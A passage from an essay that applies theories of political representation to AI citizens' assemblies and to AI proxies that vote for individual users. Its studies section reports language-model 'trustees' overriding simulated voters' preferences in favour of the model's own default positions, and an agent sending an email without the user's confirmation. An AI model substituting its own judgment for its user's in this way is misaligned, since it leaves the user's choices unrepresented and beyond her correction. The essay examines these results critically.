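The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a better account of what such a lottery achieves. In *Representation, Responsive and Indicative* (2010), he distinguishes representatives whose views follow those of the people they represent from representatives whose views are evidence of what those people think. A tenant who has to miss a meeting could send a neighbour with instructions, or she could send one who thinks as she does and let that neighbour vote freely. The like-minded neighbour is a proxy, who represents the tenant by indicating what the tenant would think.

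On Pettit's account, panel members who resemble the public can do more than provide background information, because a proxy can take part in a decision. His account also gives the Snohomish vote real weight. If the 29 members had been a simple random sample voting independently, 24 votes in favour would imply support of roughly 65 to 92 percent among residents who had gone through the same process. The members volunteered and discussed the proposals together, so the true uncertainty is larger. Still, a proposal that wins such a large majority is unlikely to appeal only to a small faction.

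The words "who had gone through the same process" matter because some members' views changed along the way. Hillary Moralez arrived hoping to stop the county's use of AI altogether and came to see that as impossible. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer by background, arrived wanting the county to get the most out of AI and began to think more about fairness. Mead said that the members probably knew more about AI than the councillors who would vote on their proposals. This is a good reason to listen to them, but it makes them less like their neighbours, who heard none of the speakers. The assembly is evidence of what residents would think after three weekends of study, so a resident who still wants to stop the county's use of AI may reasonably say that it does not speak for her.

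A proxy also needs someone to appoint her. The absent tenant picked her neighbour, but residents of Snohomish County did not pick the 29. Their elected council did authorize the assembly, though, and they can vote the councillors out, which makes Farrell's objection much weaker here. The Herald reported that the meetings and materials would be open to the public and that the council was expected to say which proposals it would reject and why. If the council explains its rejections, it will meet Pitkin's demand for reasons, and the assembly will be part of a system that can respond to people even though assembly members don't face election.

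Governments can also promise to put a panel's recommendations to a referendum. British Columbia did this when it asked 160 randomly selected citizens to review its voting system in 2004, which left the final decision to the whole electorate. About 58 percent of voters backed the proposed change in 2005, just short of the 60 percent required. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests using assemblies before and after official action on AI. An assembly could set limits on what officials may do in an emergency, and later review whether they acted legitimately. Its members would then do some of the authorizing and holding to account themselves.

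### A global assembly

The most ambitious proposal is harder to assess because no elected council governs the whole world. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, call for a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. They address the race to build the most powerful AI systems, which several company heads said in September 2026 should slow down.

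Landemore and Tang compare the race to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch a stag only if all of them stay, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag but will take the hare if they lose faith in the others. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 10 and a hare is worth 6. A hunter should stay only if the chance that all the others stay is above 60 percent. If there are four other hunters and each is 85 percent likely to stay, that chance is 0.85⁴, or about 52 percent, so the hunt collapses even though everyone is fairly trustworthy. If each were 95 percent likely to stay, the chance would be about 81 percent, and the hunter should stay.

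So a modest increase in trust could be enough, without a world government to force anyone. Landemore and Tang think this requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Evaluators whom a company hires to judge it by its own thresholds cannot reassure a rival. An assembly that neither Washington nor Beijing controls might do better. This is a strong argument for independence. By contrast, Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* suggests that the heads of AI companies may be better placed than elected leaders to run a global deliberation. They can reach hundreds of millions of people in a week, but they would also choose the questions and process the answers, much as OpenAI did in 2025.

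In Pitkin's terms, independence from governments weakens an assembly's claim to represent the public. If no government convenes an assembly, no government answers for it, and there is no world electorate to do so instead. Such an assembly might well lead rivals to trust one another even if most of the people it is supposed to represent have never heard of it.

### Who makes the claim, and who accepts it

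Saward's later theory helps explain how a panel can have influence without a mandate. He treats representation as a claim in which a maker tells an audience that a subject stands for an object, which is a particular picture of some real people. In OpenAI's case, the company is the maker, the 1,000 participants are the subject, and the object is a worldwide public that largely agrees with the Model Spec. The audience includes users, researchers and perhaps regulators. The participants did not make this claim themselves. In Snohomish County, the organizers claimed that the assembly reflected residents' views, but several members were also to present the proposals to the council, where they could make the claim in person.

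The philosopher Thomas Fossen amended this theory in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* (2019). He separates acting for people from portraying them *as* something. By reporting 80 percent agreement, OpenAI portrays people as broadly content with its rules. That portrayal could be accurate even if nobody acted for them, which Saward's scheme makes easy to miss. His scheme is good for identifying who made a portrayal and for whom, but not whether anyone should believe it. To judge that, Saward looks to the people portrayed, and few of them are likely to have seen either portrayal.

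In *Towards a General Theory of Political Representation* (2006), Rehfeld argued that a person is a representative when the relevant audience recognizes them as one under its own rules, whether or not those rules are fair. He wanted to explain how a dictator's envoy can represent a country at the United Nations. On this account, the Snohomish members represented residents once the council accepted a lottery with quotas as the way to choose them. OpenAI's participants may also count as representatives, but OpenAI itself chose them, set the rules and recognized them. For a global assembly, the relevant audience is the rival companies and governments, which would have to accept it for the stag hunt to work. Rehfeld deliberately leaves legitimacy as a separate question, and the three cases differ most on that question.

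| Pitkin's question | OpenAI, 2025 | Snohomish County, 2026 | Landemore and Tang's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorized it? | OpenAI | An elected council, to give advice | Not companies or governments; no world electorate exists |
| To whom does it answer? | Participants answer to nobody, and OpenAI keeps the decision | Members face no vote, but the council does | No public could vote it out |
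| Whom does it resemble? | A varied pool of English readers in 19 countries | Residents, on the quota traits, who were willing to attend | Humanity in its diversity, as an aim |
| Who accepts it? | OpenAI | The council; residents' view unknown | Rival companies and governments would have to |
| Does it act for people and respond to them? | It informs OpenAI, which decides | It advises a council that agreed to respond | It could help rivals slow down; a link back to the public is the hard part |

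## AI systems that decide for a person: delegate or trustee?

An AI proxy would stand for one person who chose to switch it on, whereas the 29 people who finished the Snohomish assembly stood for some 870,000 residents who had not picked them. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, describe such a proxy in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025). It would learn a citizen's views from her voting history and her conversations with it, and would need to ask her about a ballot question only if it was unsure of her position. More speculatively, she could authorize it to vote for her, or to debate and pass laws alongside millions of other proxies. Lavi (2025) proposes much the same thing in *One Person, One Bot*. Every citizen would have an AI agent that votes on each bill, and would decide how much freedom to give it and when to step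 in.

An AI proxy for one person doesn't have to act as a whole crowd would, because it can ask her what she wants. But it still needs a way to decide what to do when it hasn't asked her, or when what she wants seems bad for her.

### Copying a person

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, define a good proxy precisely in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025). They take their idea of representation from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rather than from Pitkin directly. In their account, a representative doesn't have to be a clone, which would say whatever the person would have said in every situation. It only has to lead the group to outcomes worth as much, on average, to the people involved as those the group would have reached with the person taking part. It can leave out the person's spelling mistakes and digressions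 if these make no difference to the decision.

Jarrett and colleagues tested whether language models could criticize draft statements on people's behalf. They used data from groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom. The participants wrote opinions on a political question, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticized the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained models to write the criticisms and tested them on people who were not in the training data. When the trained models replaced a whole group's criticisms, the revised statements scored about as well as those based on the participants' own criticisms. Untrained models did clearly worse. However, the scores came from another model that predicts how far people will agree with a statement, and the participants had still written their own opinions.

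If a proxy is judged by outcomes, almost anything can represent a person equally well in a procedure where her input has no effect. When the researchers replaced only one person's criticism, an AI judge found the final statements about equally close to the original whichever model had written the substitute. They think this is because the mediator tends to disregard outlying criticisms. Elections have the same problem. Suppose one vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result. A proxy that always voted the wrong way would leave the result unchanged 999,999 times in a million, yet most people would say it had misrepresented its user every time. The formal definition partly avoids this problem by taking the worst case over a range of procedures, which could include one where the person's input is decisive, but the experiment used only one mediator.

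Jarrett and colleagues intend their models for simulating group decisions and do not advocate using them in place of human accountability. Others have criticized even simulation. In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (2024), William Agnew and colleagues reviewed proposals to replace human participants in research and AI development with language models, which promised lower costs and more diverse data. They argued that the proposals conflicted with the values behind involving people, including representation and inclusion.

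### Delegates and trustees in a simulated electorate

A proxy could also try to do what is good for its user, even when she would have chosen differently. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches. It takes the distinction between delegates and trustees from Burke and the Stanford Encyclopedia, and does not cite Pitkin.

The researchers had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters: 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku then voted on each person's behalf on ten contested policies, such as more immigration and a higher minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and free trade. Each policy was worded in two opposite ways. The researchers also recorded each model's default position by asking it, without any biography, whether the policy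 would benefit society as a whole.

As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it scored how good a yes and a no would be for the voter, from 0 to 100, in the short term and in the long term. A formula then combined the two scores for each option:

total = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

The trustee votes for the option with the higher total. Here is an invented example.

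| Vote | Short-term score | Long-term score | Total if α = 0.8 | Total if α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40 | 80 | 48 | 72 |
| No | 60 | 50 | 58 | 52 |

A trustee votes no if it gives most weight to the short term and yes if it gives most weight to the long term. The vote changes at α = 0.6, so whoever sets α can decide the vote without changing any scores.

Fulay and colleagues also used a second formula, for which the model scores six successive five-year periods. The formula multiplies the first score by 1, the second by α, the third by α², and so on. A high α therefore gives the distant future nearly full weight, whereas in the first formula it gives the future very little.

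On contested policies, trustees that emphasized the long term moved towards the model's own default. Claude Sonnet matched its default in 57 percent of votes as a delegate and 72 percent as a trustee. For GPT-4o the share rose from 63 to 83 percent, and the two smaller models moved in the same direction. Averaged across the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent. Three of the four trustees voted for universal healthcare on behalf of essentially all the voters, including the 36 Republicans.

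On policies with an expert consensus, trustees mostly moved towards the experts' position. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75 percent to nearly 100 percent. But the models' defaults also matched the experts on almost all of these policies, so the same drift towards the default could have produced both results. The experiment therefore cannot show that trustees defer to experts on the right questions and leave the others to the voter.

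The shift was also uneven. On contested policies, the votes cast on behalf of Republicans matched the default 19 percent of the time under the delegate and nearly 62 percent under the trustee. For Democrats, the figure fell slightly, from 92 to 86 percent. It rose from 54 to 76 percent for voters earning less than $50,000, but only from 73 to 78 percent for those earning over $100,000. On the consensus policies, the votes cast for Republicans and poorer voters also moved towards the experts' positions, so these groups had the most to gain or lose, depending on whether the trustee was right.

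Across the two wordings of the tariff question, GPT-4o mini as a trustee voted to raise tariffs in 97 percent of cases and to keep tariffs low in every case. Fulay and colleagues suspect that this model was not capable enough to produce stable scores. A tendency to say yes can't explain the overall drift, because a model that always said yes would match its default only about half the time. When the immigration question proposed a reduction instead, average opposition still rose, from about 70 to 88 percent.

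All four models are now several generations old. The voters were invented, so nobody could check whether the delegate had predicted their votes correctly or whether they would have welcomed a trustee. More recent work uses real people. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) compares predicted votes with the votes that survey respondents reported, person by person and for whole groups. A model can predict a group's total well and still get individual votes wrong. For example, if one voter says yes and another says no, a model that gets both wrong still predicts the correct total. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tests whether personal "digital twins" can predict Brazilians' views on proposals they have not yet rated. Both tests suit delegates, but a trustee is much harder to test because no survey records which vote would have been best for someone.

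### Whose good, and whose judgment

In *Representation Rethought* (2009), Rehfeld argued that the words "delegate" and "trustee" combine three separate questions: whether the representative seeks the good of the whole or of a part, whose judgment decides what serves that good, and how much sanctions, such as the threat of losing office, affect what the representative does. Each question has two answers, so there are eight types of representative. Burke's trustee seeks the good of the nation, relies on his own judgment and pays little attention to sanctions. The classic delegate is the opposite on all three, and the old debate tends to overlook the other six types.

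| | Whose good? | Whose judgment? | Do sanctions matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burke | The nation's | His own | Little, though he lost his seat |
| Fulay and colleagues' delegate | Whatever the voter cares about | The voter's, as the model predicts it | Not simulated |
| Fulay and colleagues' trustee | The voter's own | The model's | Not simulated |

Fulay and colleagues quote Burke in support of the trustee model, but their version has a different aim from his. Margaret, one of their invented voters, is a Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. As a delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she would oppose a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As a trustee, it scored a yes vote 85 for the short term and 90 for the long term, and a no vote 50 and 40, so yes wins whatever weight α gives to each term.

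Burke would have asked whether the pension was good for the country. Margaret seems to ask much the same question, since her belief in self-reliance is a view about how society should work, not a forecast of her own finances. She could agree with all of the trustee's scores and still vote no. The experiment therefore changes two of Rehfeld's answers at once, replacing the voter's judgment with the model's and whatever she was voting for with her private benefit. A fairer test of a trustee's judgment would keep Margaret's aims fixed and ask the model how best to pursue them.

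*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) comes closer to this. It gives a model a voter's policy preferences and priorities, but not her party loyalty or social background, and asks which party she should vote for. The model judges which party would serve the aims the voter supplied.

The delegate in Fulay and colleagues' experiment is also unusual because nobody gives it instructions. It does what the voter would probably have done, a rule Pitkin rejected in the case of Jones. In Pettit's terms, the delegate's vote is evidence of what the voter thinks, but the delegate does not respond to her, and would do so only if she could correct it.

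The idea of sanctions doesn't fit AI proxies well. A user can delete a proxy that votes badly, but Rehfeld asks whether the prospect of losing the job changes how the representative behaves. The company that sells a commercial proxy has the most obvious reason to worry about losing users. It may therefore care more about keeping users happy than about whether the proxy votes well for them, and users may never notice the difference.

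### Choosing a proxy that already agrees

Some representatives need little supervision because they already want what their voters want. Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, called them "gyroscopic" because they steer by their own principles and common sense. Voters can elect such a person and then mostly leave her alone. Mansbridge later developed this idea in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, where representatives account for themselves mainly by explaining and discussing what they do, rather than through monitoring and punishment.

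Rehfeld's 2009 article criticized Mansbridge's account. In her reply, *Clarifying the Concept of Representation* (2011), Mansbridge proposed replacing the idea of the trustee with the selection model. She accepted that gyroscopic representatives rely largely on their own judgment and respond little to sanctions, but she wanted a theory that included their relationship with the voters, who choose them and can replace them. Rehfeld's categories are more useful for describing what an AI proxy is designed to do, and Mansbridge's model for judging whether it can safely be left unsupervised.

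On the selection model of representation, an AI system's drift towards its own defaults would matter much less if users could choose a system whose defaults they shared. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, however, the four systems took the same position on 16 of the 20 contested statements, and their positions leaned liberal, so a conservative would have struggled to find a like-minded trustee among them.

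Using a wider variety of models may not be enough to make agents' opinions more distinct. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps a written memory of her views, and can join discussions while she is away. The researchers measured how similar the opinions in a discussion were, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with the same phrase. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar, averaging 0.747. Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive either. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an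 interview may differ from other users. Still, the results suggest that agents fill gaps in what they know about a user with what language models generally say.

Selection also requires a record that voters can check and a representative who stays the same person after the election. A company can replace the model behind a proxy overnight. The user would then have a representative she did not choose, with the old one's name and notes.

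### What responsiveness would require

An AI proxy that was responsive in Pitkin's sense would consult the user, explain any departures from what she wants, take her objections seriously and let her dismiss it. The evidence so far suggests that it has to consult her before it acts.

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use an AI agent called OpenClaw for five tasks. One was to draft and send an email to a professor, and the agent sent it without showing a preview. On a scale from 1 to 5, students rated their trust at an average of 3.10 for this task and at least 3.80 for the others. They rated their wish to approve the agent's action at 4.65 for the email, compared with 2.85 or less for the other tasks. All 20 objected to the missing confirmation, though most thought the email itself was adequate. Pochampally and colleagues use the term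 "delegation regret" to describe how users mind that the agent acted without their approval more than they mind what it produced.

One student acknowledged telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Hobbes would say the agent acted within its authority. The student wanted a chance to reconsider before the act became final, which Hobbes's account leaves out. Students were relaxed about the agent checking which assignment to submit, although the stakes were higher, because they could verify its answer before acting on it. A vote resembles the email because it affects other people and the voter cannot take it back. The study is small, and every student did the tasks in the same order. The email also got the lowest rating for success, so disappointment with the result may explain part of the reaction.

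Correcting a proxy after it has acted seems to work badly. Habermolt's users could edit or withdraw anything their agents wrote, and a weekly email pointed each user to a recent action that might have misrepresented them. Only 8 of 91 users ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the opinions were so alike that it is unlikely all of them had looked and agreed. A correction also changes only what the agent writes in future, so earlier opinions with the same mistake remain until the user finds them. Low and colleagues point out that this problem gets worse as the agent becomes more active.

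Asking the user about every question would defeat the purpose of having a proxy. Schneier and Sanders imagine ballots with hundreds of questions. Suppose there are 300 a year and the proxy predicts its user's view correctly 90 percent of the time, and so casts 30 wrong votes. If it asks her about the 60 questions where its predictions are least certain, and these include 20 of the 30 mistakes, 10 wrong votes remain. She would answer slightly more than one question a week, which seems bearable. But a proxy can confidently predict a view she gave up last month, so it should also ask about the subjects she cares about most, however certain its predictions are.

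A trustee required to explain its decisions would have to tell Margaret, before voting yes, why the pension would probably leave her better off. If she had overlooked this, she might change her mind. If she replied that she knew and still thought the policy wrong, the proxy should vote no. A member of parliament who overrides one constituent can point to thousands of others, or to arguments in a debate that the constituent didn't hear. A proxy can't justify overriding Margaret in either way, because she is its only constituent and has already heard and rejected its argument.

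A user can easily dismiss a proxy by turning it off, though the votes it has cast still stand. Dismissal is much harder for the public. If millions of people rely on a few models with similar defaults, the same error can sway an election while each person sees at most one odd vote. Pitkin's final test, whether the system as a whole can respond to people, would then depend on the companies that train the models and the officials who run the vote. Lavi considers power the most serious problem with her own proposal, because the people able to set up such a system would have to give up their power once it worked.

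Schneier and Sanders also suggest that proxies could speak for children, animals and future generations. In Pitkin's substantive sense, a proxy for future generations would be a caretaker rather than a representative, because the people it speaks for cannot tell it when it has misunderstood them. An adult citizen can correct her proxy, as long as she has views of her own. But Schneier and Sanders say people form political views by arguing with one another, and worry that they could lose the habit if their proxies argued for them. A proxy might then predict its user's votes more and more accurately, mainly because she had begun to take her opinions from it.
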